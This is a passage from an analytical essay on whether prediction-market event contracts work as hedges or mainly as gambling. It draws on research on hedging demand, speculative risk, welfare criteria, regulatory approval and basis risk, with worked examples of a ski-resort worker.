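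The commentator Richard Hanania, who credits the essay with changing his mind about prediction markets, thinks the boom disproved its main thesis but supported some of its larger points. Exchanges had no shortage of questions that resolve quickly, while slow and serious questions still attracted little betting. Some traders are evidently willing to wait two years, though. By November 2026 people had already traded roughly $3 billion on the 2028 elections, more than the $2.7 billion they traded on the 2026 midterms, according to *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026).

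The boom in trading doesn't settle whether many people want to hedge this way. Institutional trading on Kalshi rose 4,124% in six months, but nobody can say how much of it was hedging, according to Chernikova (2026), in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*. The most suggestive sign of hedging comes from *Do Prediction Markets Forecast Cryptocurrency Volatility?* (2026), a study of Kalshi's economic markets. In the recession market, few contracts change hands on a typical day but many stay open. The study interprets this as hedging, but patient speculators would produce the same pattern.

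### Too few hedgers or too few offers

Law professors Macey and Enriques (2026) also find little hedging, after two more years and many billions of dollars of trading. In *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, they write that hedgers have so far used ordinary options and futures because prediction markets are too thin. A business often can't buy as much cover as it needs, and the contracts carry basis risk. Macey and Enriques put the value of all outstanding contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi's US platforms at less than $500 million.

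Their evidence is mostly about large firms, and much of it comes from one New York Times report in June 2026. They also note that individuals and small accounts use event contracts to target specific yes-or-no risks, which is much closer to what the ski worker would be doing, but they don't say how many do so.

Whitaker and Mazlish think prediction markets are thin because few people want to hedge, while Macey and Enriques think hedgers stay away because the markets are thin. A firm that reliably offered fair prices would attract hedgers if Macey and Enriques are right, but would find few customers if the problem is weak demand.

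*Response to "Why prediction markets aren't popular"* (2024), a reply published four days after the essay, points out that weather and volatility derivatives are also zero-sum, yet both have robust markets. Weather derivatives pay according to measurements such as temperature. Volatility derivatives pay according to how much traders expect share prices to swing, as measured by the VIX index. The reply adds that VIX contracts took five or six years to attract much trading, and that governments sometimes have to start a market. The US government introduced inflation-linked bonds in 1997, and its agriculture department created crop insurance that pays out according to a rainfall index.

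Whitaker and Mazlish already say that hedging can sustain a zero-sum market, so they can accept the first part of this objection. An energy company that sells less gas in a warm winter has a large loss to offset every few years, and it can pay staff to arrange the hedge. A household lacks the scale and the staff to do this. The history of the VIX is a better objection, because it means that a few years of low trading volume are weak evidence about eventual demand.

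The weakest part of the essay's argument is its claim that banks have every incentive to serve any significant demand for hedging, so if they haven't built a product, the demand is probably small. A bank also needs to cover the cost of serving each customer. Suppose it costs $5,000 to draft and sell a tailored contract, and the loading is 10% of the expected payout. The expected payout must then be at least $50,000 for the loading to cover the cost. The ski worker's expected payout is $400, so no bank would offer the hedge however much the worker wanted it. Quintenz makes a similar point about small businesses.

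### Turning down a free hedge

A better test is to offer people a hedge and see whether they take it. Morewedge, Tang and Larrick did this with American voters and sports fans in *Betting Your Favorite to Win* (2016). In two of their studies, they offered college sports fans a real bet that cost nothing and paid $5 if their team lost, and more than 45% refused. In *Putting All of Your Eggs in One Basket* (2015), the summary of a talk on this research, Morewedge reports 46% for basketball fans who were about to attend the game.

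These fans turned down a free bet that would have left them $5 better off after a defeat and no worse off after a win. Neither optimism about the team nor a general dislike of hedging explained the refusals. According to The Journalist's Resource's *Most people won’t bet against favorite candidates, teams*, comparing the bet to insurance made no difference. The researchers concluded that fans refused because accepting would have felt like evidence of their own disloyalty. More people accepted when the payout was larger or would go to charity.

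This is a problem for election hedges. A worker on a programme that one party has promised to end probably supports the other party, so hedging would mean betting on their own side to lose. Late snow and inflation are different because few people see either outcome as part of their identity. Participants readily accepted hedges that didn't touch their identity, so these experiments give little reason to expect the ski worker to refuse. How people treated $5 is also a weak guide to how they would treat a $2,000 payout.

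Some people who refuse to hedge may also be misjudging how they will feel. *Does it pay to bet on your favourite to win?* (Kossuth, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2020) followed 94 England supporters through six matches of the 2018 World Cup. Before each match, some could keep £3 or bet it on either team or a draw. For others, a coin flip decided which team the £3 would back. Those with a choice were reluctant to bet against England, but backing England made them no happier after a win. After a defeat, people who had backed England became much less happy, while the happiness of those who had bet against it changed less. This held even when the coin had chosen for them. It is a small study of student volunteers, but it suggests that people expect hedging to feel worse than it does.

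Another obstacle is that many people don't understand what a hedge is worth. Frederick, Levis and colleagues (2018), in *Valuing bets and hedges*, described two vouchers for a single coin toss, one paying $10 on heads and the other $10 on tails. Together they guarantee $10. Someone who would pay at most $3 for the heads voucher should therefore pay up to $7 for the tails voucher once they own the first. The researchers showed 505 people this argument beside a mistaken one, that both vouchers must be worth $3 because they have the same chance of paying. Only 53 chose the correct argument.

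In another of their tests, 182 people imagined that they had an 80% chance of winning $100. They then said how much they would pay for a hedge that paid $100 in the other 20% of cases, which is also the ski worker's chance of a bad winter. The average answer was $38, although the expected payout was $20. This is weak evidence of strong demand, because people seem to have paid little attention to the odds. They offered between $39 and $41 for hedges that would pay 40%, 60% or 80% of the time.

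### Flood insurance at a discount

Real insurance purchases involve much larger sums than these experiments. In *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance*, Wagner (2021) studied the US government's flood insurance programme in 20 Atlantic and Gulf Coast states from 2001 to 2017, using data on more than 70 million policies, as well as claims and houses. Wagner estimated how buyers respond to price by using laws passed in 2012 and 2014 that raised premiums for older houses in high-risk flood zones. The comparison group was newer houses, which had to stand on raised foundations and did not face the same increases.

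The average premium in these zones was only about two-thirds of what the owner could expect to receive in claims (a loading of about −33%), so buying cover would make owners money on average as well as reduce their risk. More than 40% of owners still had no cover, although standard theory predicts that every owner who dislikes risk would buy at that price. Wagner estimates that only about half of owners would pay a premium equal to their expected claims. A further 10% price cut would increase purchases by only about 2.5%.

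This also happens outside flood insurance. Collier and colleagues cite several studies, including one on health insurance, in which households would pay far less for coverage than their expected losses, and say the reason is still unclear. For flood insurance, Wagner's calculations suggest that lack of credit and hopes of a government bailout play only a small part. Underestimating the risk seems to matter more.

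On an exchange, people who underestimate a risk can bet against it, which could leave them worse off than if they had done nothing. With flood insurance, they can only decline to buy it. Suppose the ski worker thinks the chance of a late opening is 10%, when it is really 20%. "Yes" at $0.22 then looks overpriced, and "no" at $0.78 looks cheap. If the worker buys "no" and the opening is late, the worker loses the stake as well as the wages.

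Wagner calculates that making homeowners in high-risk zones buy flood insurance would increase overall welfare, because many who refuse it seem to undervalue it. The flood evidence therefore supports the prediction that few people would choose to hedge with event contracts, but it doesn't show that few would benefit.

### Why insurance sells anyway

Frederick and colleagues note that Americans spend more than a trillion dollars a year on insurance. Much of that spending doesn't require anyone to decide to hedge. Mortgage lenders require fire insurance, and nearly every state requires drivers to carry liability insurance. Many employers arrange health insurance for their staff and deduct the worker's share from wages. When people do have a choice, an agent working on commission often suggests the policy, works out how much cover they need and reminds them to renew.

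A legal requirement does little if nobody enforces it. Standard home insurance in the United States excludes floods. Owners in high-risk zones with federally backed mortgages are supposed to buy separate flood insurance, but many don't know about the rule. Wagner cites a case study in which 45% of high-risk owners had such mortgages and only 16% had flood insurance. Where no such rule applies, few people buy flood insurance, according to Bradt, Kousky and Wing (2021).

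No law or lender requires the ski worker to hold an event contract. A mortgage lender has little reason to require one, because late snow doesn't damage the house. A resort might instead buy late-opening contracts for its seasonal staff and pass on any payout, which would spare them the upfront cost and the work of choosing a contract. But the resort decides when the mountain opens, so other traders would be wary of selling it the contracts.

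Exchanges have made more progress in replacing the agent, mainly for small businesses. In August 2026 Kalshi launched Blanket, a service meant to help them hedge (Lichtenberg, *Kalshi launches 'Blanket' to help small businesses hedge against risk*, 2026). Kalshi says hundreds of small businesses now hedge on its exchange (CBS News, *Small businesses roll the dice on Kalshi to manage their risks*, 2026). Kalshi also did part of an agent's job when it emailed Gouker, naming a risk and a contract that matched it.

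A good agent would then ask what the customer stands to lose and how many contracts would cover it. That advice is hard to pay for on a small trade. At a loading of 10%, the ski worker's whole hedge brings in $40, and most of that has to go to whoever takes the other side.

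## The case that these markets add more risk than they remove

If few people use an exchange to hedge, most of its trades will be between people who have no loss to offset. The harshest critics of prediction markets argue that such trades leave the traders worse off as a group, even though they all chose to trade.

Suppose Maria thinks a party has a 60% chance of winning an election and Sam thinks it has a 40% chance. Neither has a job or savings that depend on the result. Maria buys 2,000 "yes" contracts at $0.50 and Sam takes the other side, so each stakes $1,000. Maria expects to gain 0.6 × $1,000 − 0.4 × $1,000 = $200, and by the same calculation Sam also expects to gain $200. They can't both be right, because the bet only moves $1,000 from one of them to the other, so their average gains must add up to zero whatever the true chance is. If it is 55%, Maria gains $100 on average and Sam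 loses $100.

The risk doesn't cancel out in the same way. Neither of them had a stake in the election before, and now each will end up $1,000 richer or poorer. By the same approximation as for the ski worker, bearing that risk costs someone with $24,000 and a relative risk aversion of 3 about $60. The pair is therefore about $120 worse off, although each expects to be $140 better off.

If the assumptions of the no-trade theorem held, Maria would take Sam's offer as a warning and refuse it. But here they know each other's opinions, and each thinks the other is wrong.

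### When a new contract raises total risk

*Speculation and Risk Sharing with New Financial Assets* (Simsek, 2013) models people who trade both to share risks and to bet on their opinions. It divides the average variance of traders' wealth into uninsurable variance, which would remain if everyone agreed about the odds and traded only to share risks, and speculative variance, which comes from disagreement. In the model, a new security can only lower uninsurable variance and can only raise speculative variance, so average risk rises when speculative variance increases by more than uninsurable variance falls.

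Simsek's simplest example has two traders whose incomes move in exactly opposite directions, like the ski worker and the golf worker, whose incomes each change by $2,000 depending on the opening date. As long as both put the chance of a late opening at 20%, trading at $0.20 removes all their risk. If the ski worker's estimate is lower than 20% and the golf worker's is higher by the same amount, the price stays at $0.20, but the ski worker thinks it is too high and the golf worker thinks it is too low. With $24,000 of wealth and a relative risk aversion of 3, they trade 500 fewer contracts for each percentage point between their estimates and the price.

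| Ski worker's estimate | Golf worker's estimate | What the ski worker does | Amount each has riding on the opening date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Buys 2,000 contracts | $0 |
| 18% | 22% | Buys 1,000 | $1,000 |
| 16% | 24% | Nothing | $2,000 |
| 14% | 26% | Sells 1,000 | $3,000 |

In the last row, the ski worker ends up betting against a late opening. Let *d* be the distance between each worker's estimate and the price. The market increases their risk when

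*d* > (*g*/*W*) × *p*(1 − *p*) × *L*,

which is 4 percentage points with these numbers. For a $500 loss it would be only 1 point, so a small disagreement is enough to turn a market in small risks into a betting market. Real workers may be more passive than this and simply not trade, which leaves them no worse off than before.

Simsek's *Financial Innovation and Portfolio Risks* adds trading costs to the example. In its model, lower costs reduce risk when disagreement is below the threshold and increase it when disagreement is above. The narrow spreads that hedgers need also make gambling cheaper.

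Even a contract whose odds nobody disputes can increase risk. Suppose two traders disagree about whether a resort's new snow machines will let it open early, but agree about the weather. A contract on the opening date exposes them to both the machines and the weather, so they bet cautiously. If the exchange adds a snowfall contract, they can use it to cancel out the weather risk and bet on the machines alone. Simsek calls this the hedge-more/bet-more effect. In the model, if the two sources of risk matter equally, the second contract doubles both the size of each trader's bet and the variance of their wealth.

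Simsek then tested contracts on national incomes, which Stefano Athanasoulis and Robert Shiller had designed in 2001 for the G7, a group of seven large rich economies. If everyone agrees about growth, a full set of these contracts reduces the standard deviation of a person's yearly consumption from 2.46% of income to 2.13%. But average risk rises instead if two people chosen at random differ by about 0.05 percentage points in their forecasts of a country's growth. Professional forecasters disagree much more. From 1992 to 2011, the middle half of their forecasts for US growth spanned 0.70 percentage points on average.

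This problem is serious for Shiller's markets in national income, because a rich country's average income varies so little from year to year that there is little risk to remove. It is less serious for a hedge against losing a winter's wages. People in the model can also borrow freely to bet, whereas an exchange that requires full collateral limits them to the cash they have. Simsek also notes that forecasters may differ partly because they have private information, which would make their disagreement look larger than it is. In related work, Simsek found that traders can learn from past payouts until their disagreements disappear. That seems more likely for monthly inflation than for an election that happens once.

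The model also gives a reason to doubt that exchanges will choose the most useful contracts. In it, a profit-seeking market maker introduces the securities that reduce risk the most if everyone agrees about the odds, but the ones that increase risk the most if disagreements are large enough, because people will then pay more to bet than to hedge. The football parlays that made up most of Kalshi's volume on a record weekend look like the second case, although people also buy parlays for fun, which the model leaves out.

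### Whether a bet counts as a benefit

Economists usually call a change an improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off (a Pareto improvement), and they normally let people judge this by their own beliefs. Maria and Sam's bet is an improvement by this standard, and so are Simsek's new securities, however much risk they add.

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, illustrate the problem with a story about two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, who disagreed about whether a pillow had a natural filling. Each was 90% sure of being right, so they bet $100. Settling the bet meant cutting the pillow open, and the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to gain $35, but together they were certain to lose the $50 spent on a new pillow.

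Their criterion judges an outcome under every belief in the range between those of the people involved, applying the same belief to everybody each time. An outcome that is inefficient under all of these beliefs counts as inefficient, without anyone having to decide who is right. At Maria's 60%, the bet gives her $200 on average at Sam's expense, so Sam could hand her $200 instead and spare them both the risk. At Sam's 40%, Maria should pay him instead. At 50%, they should call off the bet. The ski worker's trade with the golf worker does better because, at modest levels of disagreement, it reduces risk under every belief in the range.

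The criterion applies only if the planner is sure that some beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that the two economists may have enjoyed the bet enough to justify the cost of a pillow. The criterion can also fail to give an answer. If Bob had thought the pillow was poisonous and that removing it would benefit society by $100, the bet would look good under his belief and bad under Joe's. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise against intervening in such cases.

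Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a milder change. They count a trade as an improvement only if everyone involved prefers it and would still prefer it under some single shared belief. No single probability gives both Maria and Sam a positive expected gain, so their bet doesn't qualify. The ski worker's purchase of 1,000 contracts at $0.22 does qualify, because if everyone puts the chance at 20%, the worker gets protection worth more to them than it costs and the sellers expect to make $20. The traders can disagree, as long as their disagreement isn't the only reason to trade. Gilboa and colleagues reject the argument that a pure bet must be good because both sides chose it, but they don't call such a bet harmful.

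Many people will object that adults are entitled to act on their own opinions. Simsek accepts that the usual standard is arguably right when people disagree because of different experiences rather than bias. It is also hard to know whose beliefs are distorted, and economists are still studying what a planner should do about it, as in *Robust Social Planning* (2025). The objection is a good argument against banning Maria and Sam's bet, even if nobody used the market to hedge. It is a weaker argument for counting their expected $400 as a benefit when a regulator decides whether a new market is in the public interest. If the true probability lies between their two estimates, at least $200 of that gain does not exist, and the rest is somebody else's loss.

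### Missing markets and early news

A new market can also do harm when everyone agrees about the odds. In 1975 the economist Oliver Hart showed that opening one more market can make everyone worse off if other markets are still missing. The harm comes through prices. Suppose rents in a ski town fall in a snowless winter, which gives workers some protection. If many workers hold contracts that pay out in such a winter, they can keep paying the old rents, so rents stay up and workers without contracts lose that protection. Landlords gain in this case, but Hart found an example in which nobody gains.

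Arrow's theorem is about a complete set of markets, and Hart's result means that moving closer to a complete set isn't always an improvement. Hart's result matters little for small hedging markets, though, because a few hundred seasonal workers with contracts would hardly affect the town's rents.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that early public information can prevent people from insuring. Suppose someone publishes a perfect snow forecast in September, before the ski worker and the golf worker have traded. If it predicts a late opening, nobody will sell the contract for less than the $1 it will pay. If it predicts an opening on time, the contract is worthless. Either way, the forecast stops each worker from trading away a risk that costs them about $40 to bear. That leaves them worse off unless the news helps them in some other way, such as by giving the ski worker time to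 find another job.

A prediction market publishes this kind of information whenever its price moves. People who have already bought a hedge keep it, but anyone who buys after the first bad forecast has to pay more. Hedgers therefore need the market to open and attract offers well before the news comes in.

Traders may also spend too much on getting information first. Posner and Weyl (2013), in *An FDA for Financial Innovation*, trace this point to Hirshleifer too. An earlier version of the paper mentions a $300 million cable that cut communication time between Chicago and New York by three milliseconds. Traders could profit from the cable, but farmers don't need grain prices three milliseconds sooner.

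Supporters of prediction markets reply that prices help people who never trade. A café in a ski town could check the odds of a late opening before hiring staff for December. Simsek calls this benefit the most important thing missing from the model. Brunnermeier and colleagues show that disagreement can even give traders more reason to pay for information. In their example, a trader can pay to find out whether there is any risk to share. When beliefs agree, the trader gets only half of the total benefit and may not pay. Some disagreement makes the information more valuable to the trader, who also hopes to win bets with it. With too much disagreement, the trader buys information that costs more than it is worth to the two sides together.

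This benefit depends on the question, not on the number of hedgers. Forecasts of interest rates and late snow can change what people do, but the price of a four-leg football parlay probably can't, however much money people stake on it.

### Approving contracts the way regulators approve drugs

Posner and Weyl would require firms to get approval for new financial products, much as drug makers need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The main test would be whether people are likely to use the product "more often for insurance than for gambling", in the words of their abstract. They present it as a revival of insurable interest, the old rule that a buyer of insurance must stand to lose from the insured event.

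For a late-opening contract, the agency would first estimate how many ski workers, hotel owners and others would lose money from a late start. It would then ask what other protection they could buy, and how much more this contract would be worth to them. Next it would estimate demand from gamblers, using records of similar products and surveys of how widely forecasters disagree. If it couldn't tell in advance, it could approve the contract provisionally and demand trading data later.

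A contract on a mountain opening late might well pass, since few outsiders care when a particular mountain opens. A football contract would almost certainly fail. An election contract is harder to judge, because some people's jobs depend on elections, but elections also attract many gamblers. Posner and Weyl thought political markets might earn approval for the information they produce, and that markets on celebrities' lives probably would not. They said it was unclear whether prediction markets in general do more good than harm.

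The economist John Cochrane objected on his blog, The Grumpy Economist (2012), that people can't agree on the difference between hedging and speculation even for shares and options. Regulators may also be poor judges of financial products. Truth on the Market's *Potential Problems with an FDA Model for Regulating Financial Products* (2012) describes how Massachusetts banned sales of Apple's shares when the company went public, because officials thought the price was too high.

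Cochrane's objection is weaker against a contract on a single event, because an exchange can ask whether the buyer will lose money if the event happens. Posner and Weyl suggest that where this is easy to check, an agency could approve a product only for buyers who would lose money. Kalshi could ask to see a concert ticket before selling cover against cancellation, or a resort payslip before selling cover against late snow.

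A strict version of this rule would leave hedgers with nobody to trade with. The golf worker is a natural seller, but few risks are matched by an equal and opposite risk, so hedgers need speculators. A better rule for an exchange would require at least one hedger in each opening trade and let anyone take the other side. It would also have to let market makers buy contracts back from hedgers who want to get out early.

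### How many hedgers are enough

Hedgers need speculators to take the other side of their trades, which justifies those trades but not all the trades that speculators make with one another. Supporters could answer that trades between speculators keep the market active enough for a hedger to find a fair price. Whether this benefit is worth the added risk depends on how many hedgers there are and how much each speculator bets.

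Suppose hedgers buy a share *s* of all the contracts and speculators buy the rest. Speculators also sell all of them. Each hedger covers a loss of *L* dollars, each speculator holds *x* contracts, and everyone has the same wealth and caution. Counting both sides, speculators hold (2 − *s*)/*s* contracts for every contract that a hedger holds. The cost of a risk grows with the square of its size, so

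risk added / risk removed = ((2 − *s*)/*s*) × (*x*/*L*).

The market reduces total risk only if *x* is below *Ls*/(2 − *s*). For hedgers with $2,000 to lose, the limits are as follows.

| Hedgers' share of purchases | Most that each speculator can hold before total risk rises |
|---|---|
| 50% | 667 contracts |
| 20% | 222 contracts |
| 5% | 51 contracts |
| 1% | 10 contracts |

A market can do some good even if hedgers make only 5% of the purchases, as long as the gamblers bet very little. If the gamblers each hold 500 contracts, the market adds almost ten times as much risk as it removes. When positions vary in size, the biggest ones affect the total risk most. But a speculator with ten times a hedger's wealth can hold ten times as many contracts before reaching the limit, and a large trading firm can hold far more.

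Posner and Weyl suggest two ways to apply their test after provisional approval. The crude way is to ban a product if speculative contracts outnumber hedging contracts. The better but harder way is to compare the harm from gambling with the benefit from hedging. A market with 5% hedgers and thousands of $20 bets fails the crude version but passes the better one. Both versions require knowing the hedgers' share, which trading records don't show.

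### Small traders

The risk from a single $20 bet on a match does almost no harm. For someone with $24,000, the risk of an even bet that size is as bad as losing about two cents, which is a low price for an evening's excitement. Large bets, repeated bets and losses to better-informed traders do more damage. Long shots are especially poor bets because they tend to be overpriced.

Profits on these exchanges seem to go to very few people. *Use with Caution*, a student article (Belyantsev, 2026), cites a New York Times finding that 0.04% of Polymarket addresses made roughly 70% of the profits. This is weak evidence about harm, because one person can use several addresses and the figure doesn't show whether the losers were thousands of people who each lost $20 or a smaller number who lost their savings.

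Evidence from the stock market is older but more direct. Simsek cites a 2000 study by Brad Barber and Terrance Odean, who found that the American households that traded most often trailed the market by more than 5% a year. Those households at least owned shares, which tend to rise over time, so people who trade event contracts as often may well do worse.

Simsek's measure of risk leaves out this transfer of money from small traders to professionals, because one side's loss is the other's gain. But losing $500 hurts a worker with $6,000 much more than winning it helps a trading firm. Hedgers can lose this way too, since the exchange that sells them protection against late snow also offers bets on football. The best hedge leaves the ski worker with $24,000 about $10 better off, while twenty even bets of $100 over the season would add enough risk to leave the same worker about $12.50 worse off,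 before any fees.

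## How closely a contract's payout matches one person's loss

The example so far assumes that the ski worker loses $2,000 if the mountain opens late and nothing otherwise. Real wages depend on more than the opening date. A resort may open late but pay its staff to repair lifts, or open on time and then cut shifts because few visitors come. The contract's payout depends only on the opening date, so the worker carries basis risk, which is the risk that the payout won't match the lost wages.

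Suppose the worker loses the $2,000 in 80% of late openings and 5% of on-time ones. The overall chance of losing the wages is still 20% (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.05), but there are now four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Chance | No hedge | 1,500 contracts | 2,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late opening, wages lost | 16% | −$2,000 | −$830 | −$440 |
| Late opening, wages kept | 4% | $0 | +$1,170 | +$1,560 |
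| On-time opening, wages lost | 4% | −$2,000 | −$2,330 | −$2,440 |
| On-time opening, wages kept | 76% | $0 | −$330 | −$440 |

In one season out of 25, the fully hedged worker loses both the wages and the $440 spent on contracts, which is worse than not hedging.

The correlation between loss and payout measures how closely they match. For each dollar, the loss and the payout both have a variance of 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. The probability that both occur is also 0.16, so their covariance is 0.16 − 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.12 and their correlation is 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75. The hedge that reduces variance the most is the covariance divided by the variance of the payout, which is also 0.75 contracts per dollar of loss, or 1,500 contracts for a $2,000 loss. This hedge removes 0.75², or 56%, of the variance. Buying 2,000 contracts removes only 50%, so the last 500 add risk.

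Price reduces the best hedge further. If the contract always matches the loss, the best hedge is roughly *L* − *U*, where *U* is the part of the loss that isn't worth covering at the contract's price. With basis risk, the best hedge falls to roughly *ρL* − *U*, where *ρ* is the correlation, assuming the loss and the payout have the same probability. *U* is $1,000 for a worker with $24,000, so at a correlation of 0.5 that worker should buy nothing. The table gives exact solutions for a correlation of 0.75, with relative risk aversion still at 3 and the price at $0.22.

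| Wealth | Best hedge, perfect match | Gain | Best hedge with basis risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $24,000 | 1,060 contracts | $13 | 600 contracts | $4 |
| $12,000 | 1,540 contracts | $60 | 1,090 contracts | $30 |
| $6,000 | 1,780 contracts | $196 | 1,320 contracts | $109 |

Basis risk removes about two-thirds of the gain for the richest of these workers and a little under half for the poorest. A worker with few savings still has a good reason to buy, even though the contract fails in one out of five bad years.

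### Why the most cautious people may buy the least

Index insurance pays based on a measured quantity, such as rainfall at a weather station, rather than the holder's proven loss. An event contract on the weather is nearly the same product. *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance* (Clarke, 2011) models who should buy such insurance, using the same four outcomes that the ski worker faces.

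A full hedge raises the ski worker's largest possible loss from $2,000 to $2,440, so someone who cares only about the worst outcome should buy nothing. Someone who doesn't mind risk should also buy nothing, because the contract costs more than it pays on average. Only people between these two extremes should buy. The table applies this to a ski worker with $6,000.

| Relative risk aversion | Best hedge, perfect match | Best hedge with basis risk |
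|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,350 contracts | 910 contracts |
| 3 | 1,780 contracts | 1,320 contracts |
| 5 | 1,870 contracts | 1,330 contracts |
| 10 | 1,930 contracts | 1,030 contracts |
| 20 | 1,970 contracts | 550 contracts |
| 50 | 1,990 contracts | 220 contracts |

Clarke also derived an upper limit on how much cover it makes sense to buy for people who grow more willing to take a given gamble as they get richer. For the ski worker, the limit is about 77% of the loss, or roughly 1,550 contracts, however cautious the worker is.

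Under Clarke's rule, a contract that pays $1 is too expensive for anyone who dislikes risk unless its price in dollars is lower than the probability that it pays out in a year when the buyer has a loss. For the ski worker that probability is 0.80, so a price of $0.22 is well below the limit. If the contract paid out in only 30% of the worker's bad years, a worker who paid more than $0.30 would lose money on it on average even in those years.

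Clarke tested the rule on maize insurance sold in a developing country in 2009, using 261 pairs of yearly harvests and the payouts the weather would have triggered. No farmer who disliked risk and weighed outcomes by their probabilities should have paid more than 1.75 times the expected payout for this insurance. The harvest figures were averages for whole subdistricts, so the payouts probably matched a single farm's losses less closely.

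The most cautious buyers would want full cover if the seller refunded a contract's price whenever they had a loss but the contract didn't pay. Kalshi does something similar with its JFK contract, refunding stakes after a cyberattack. But Kalshi can find out why an airport closed more easily than whether one worker lost shifts. A refund for lost shifts would require proof of loss, which event contracts are supposed to avoid.

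Caring only about the worst outcome is extreme, and some people have the more practical goal of keeping their savings above a certain level. Suppose the worker with $6,000 will lose their flat if they end the winter with less than $5,000. A full hedge cuts the chance of that from 20% to 4%, although it leaves them poorer in the 4% of cases where it fails. Clarke makes the same point about policies that aim to keep people above a poverty line.

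### What farmers did when they could buy index insurance

The best field evidence on index insurance comes from farming households in poor countries. Many are effectively small businesses, but a failed harvest harms the household directly, much as lost wages would.

*Barriers to Household Risk Management* (Cole, Giné and colleagues, 2013) reports randomised trials of rainfall insurance in the Indian states of Andhra Pradesh and Gujarat. Of the households sampled, 89% called drought their most important risk. Policies cost as little as a dollar, and households could buy as many as they liked. About a quarter of the households that received a visit or other marketing bought insurance, compared with almost none of the others in the same villages. Nearly all buyers bought only one policy, which was too little to protect a season's income.

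These policies were expensive, with expected payouts of between 33% and 57% of the price. Clarke argues that at such prices, refusing to buy may have been a sound financial decision rather than a sign of poor understanding.

Price and basis risk can't explain all the refusals, though. The researchers gave some Gujarat households discount coupons of random value. In one district, the largest coupon cut the price of a policy from 44 rupees to 14, and the policy's expected payout was about 24 rupees. Fewer than half of the households that received very large discounts bought a policy, despite an expected return of around 70%. In Clarke's model, anyone who isn't infinitely cautious should buy at least some cover at such a price.

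Cole and colleagues found evidence of other obstacles. Paying households 100 rupees instead of 25 for their time raised purchases by 140%. The larger payment was enough to buy one policy, which suggests that many households were short of cash, although some may have bought out of obligation. Demand was 36% higher when a trusted local agent vouched for the person explaining the policy. A short lesson on how rainfall in millimetres relates to soil moisture made no significant difference.

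Demand was stronger in northern Ghana. In *Agricultural Decisions After Relaxing Credit and Risk Constraints*, Karlan, Osei and colleagues offered maize farmers rainfall insurance at prices that varied at random between communities. The expected payout was about $9.58 per acre. At $1.30 per acre, 85% of farmers bought the insurance (402 of 475), and at $5.25, 67% did (261 of 392). When the price was roughly equal to the expected payout, 40% to 50% bought it, and the buyers insured more than 60% of their cultivated land.

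Wagner's estimate of demand for fairly priced flood insurance in America was similar. Flood insurance pays on actual damage, so basis risk is probably not the main reason people turn down fairly priced cover. But the two groups differ in almost every other way, and there is also evidence that buyers care about basis risk. Ward and Makhija (2018), in *New modalities for managing drought risk in rainfed agriculture*, asked farmers in Odisha, India, to choose between products that combined drought-tolerant rice with weather insurance. The value farmers placed on these products was very sensitive to basis risk.

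The Ghana trial also shows that imperfect cover can help. Insured farmers spent about $266 more on their farms than the control group, which spent an average of $2,058. In the control group, 23% of households had missed meals for lack of money, and the share was 8 percentage points lower among insured households. But the insured farmers got their cover free or, in most cases, at a discount, so the trial doesn't show that it was worth its full price.

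An exchange would avoid some of these problems. A 10% loading is far below what the Indian households paid, and full collateral should reassure buyers that the money for a payout exists. But buyers short of cash would still have to pay in advance, and buyers could still be disappointed when they receive nothing. A contract on an event with a 20% chance each year pays nothing in four years out of five, on average. In Ghana, demand rose after farmers or people they knew received a payout, and fell among those who had bought cover and then had good rain.

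### Stations, thresholds, dates and wording

A contract may settle on data recorded some distance from the buyer. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes two contracts on the highest temperature in New York City. Kalshi's settled on readings from Central Park and Polymarket's on readings from LaGuardia Airport, and the two places often record different temperatures. Gebele and Matthes used language models to find matching contracts across platforms and had a person check a sample. The models and the person both wrongly classed these two contracts as the same, so an ordinary buyer could easily make the same mistake.

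Kalshi's square-kilometre rainfall contracts should make distance a smaller problem, but income doesn't depend only on the weather. *The Missing Hedge Layer* (2026), a newsletter from Waterhouse VC, an investment firm that sees a business opportunity in matching hedgers with contracts, gives the example of a Los Angeles ice-cream shop that hedges with temperature contracts. The shop's sales fall by about 20% when the temperature drops below 70°F, but it could still be busy on a cold day, when the contract pays out, or empty on a warm one, when it doesn't.

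The storm strength that triggers a payout matters as much as the location. J. Robert Hunter, a former Texas insurance commissioner, suggests in Insurance Journal's *Predicting the Insurability of Prediction Markets* (2026) that Florida homeowners could use hurricane contracts to cover their deductible, the first part of a claim that the insurer doesn't pay. Suppose the deductible is $10,000, and a contract that pays $1 if a Category 3 hurricane hits the county costs $0.10. Covering the full deductible takes 10,000 contracts, which cost $1,000. They pay $10,000 if the storm crosses the far side of the county and doesn't damage the house, but nothing if a Category 2 storm tears off the roof.

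Insurers and large customers can negotiate how much of a loss the customer bears and the most the policy will pay. The economist Robert Hartwig told Insurance Journal that prediction markets are "pretty inflexible" on such terms. Someone with a deductible to cover can set the maximum payout by choosing how many contracts to buy, but can't make a contract pay less for light damage than for heavy damage.

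A contract can also cover the wrong period. The policies in Andhra Pradesh split the monsoon into three phases, and farmers could buy cover for each one separately. A farmer who covered only the early phase had no protection against a later drought. Similarly, a contract on the opening date would not pay the ski worker if the mountain opened on time but the snow melted in January.

A contract can be a poor hedge when an ordinary word in it has several possible meanings. A ski resort might "open" with only one beginners' lift running, while most of its seasonal staff stay at home without pay. A seasonal worker needs a contract that says how many lifts or runs must be open.

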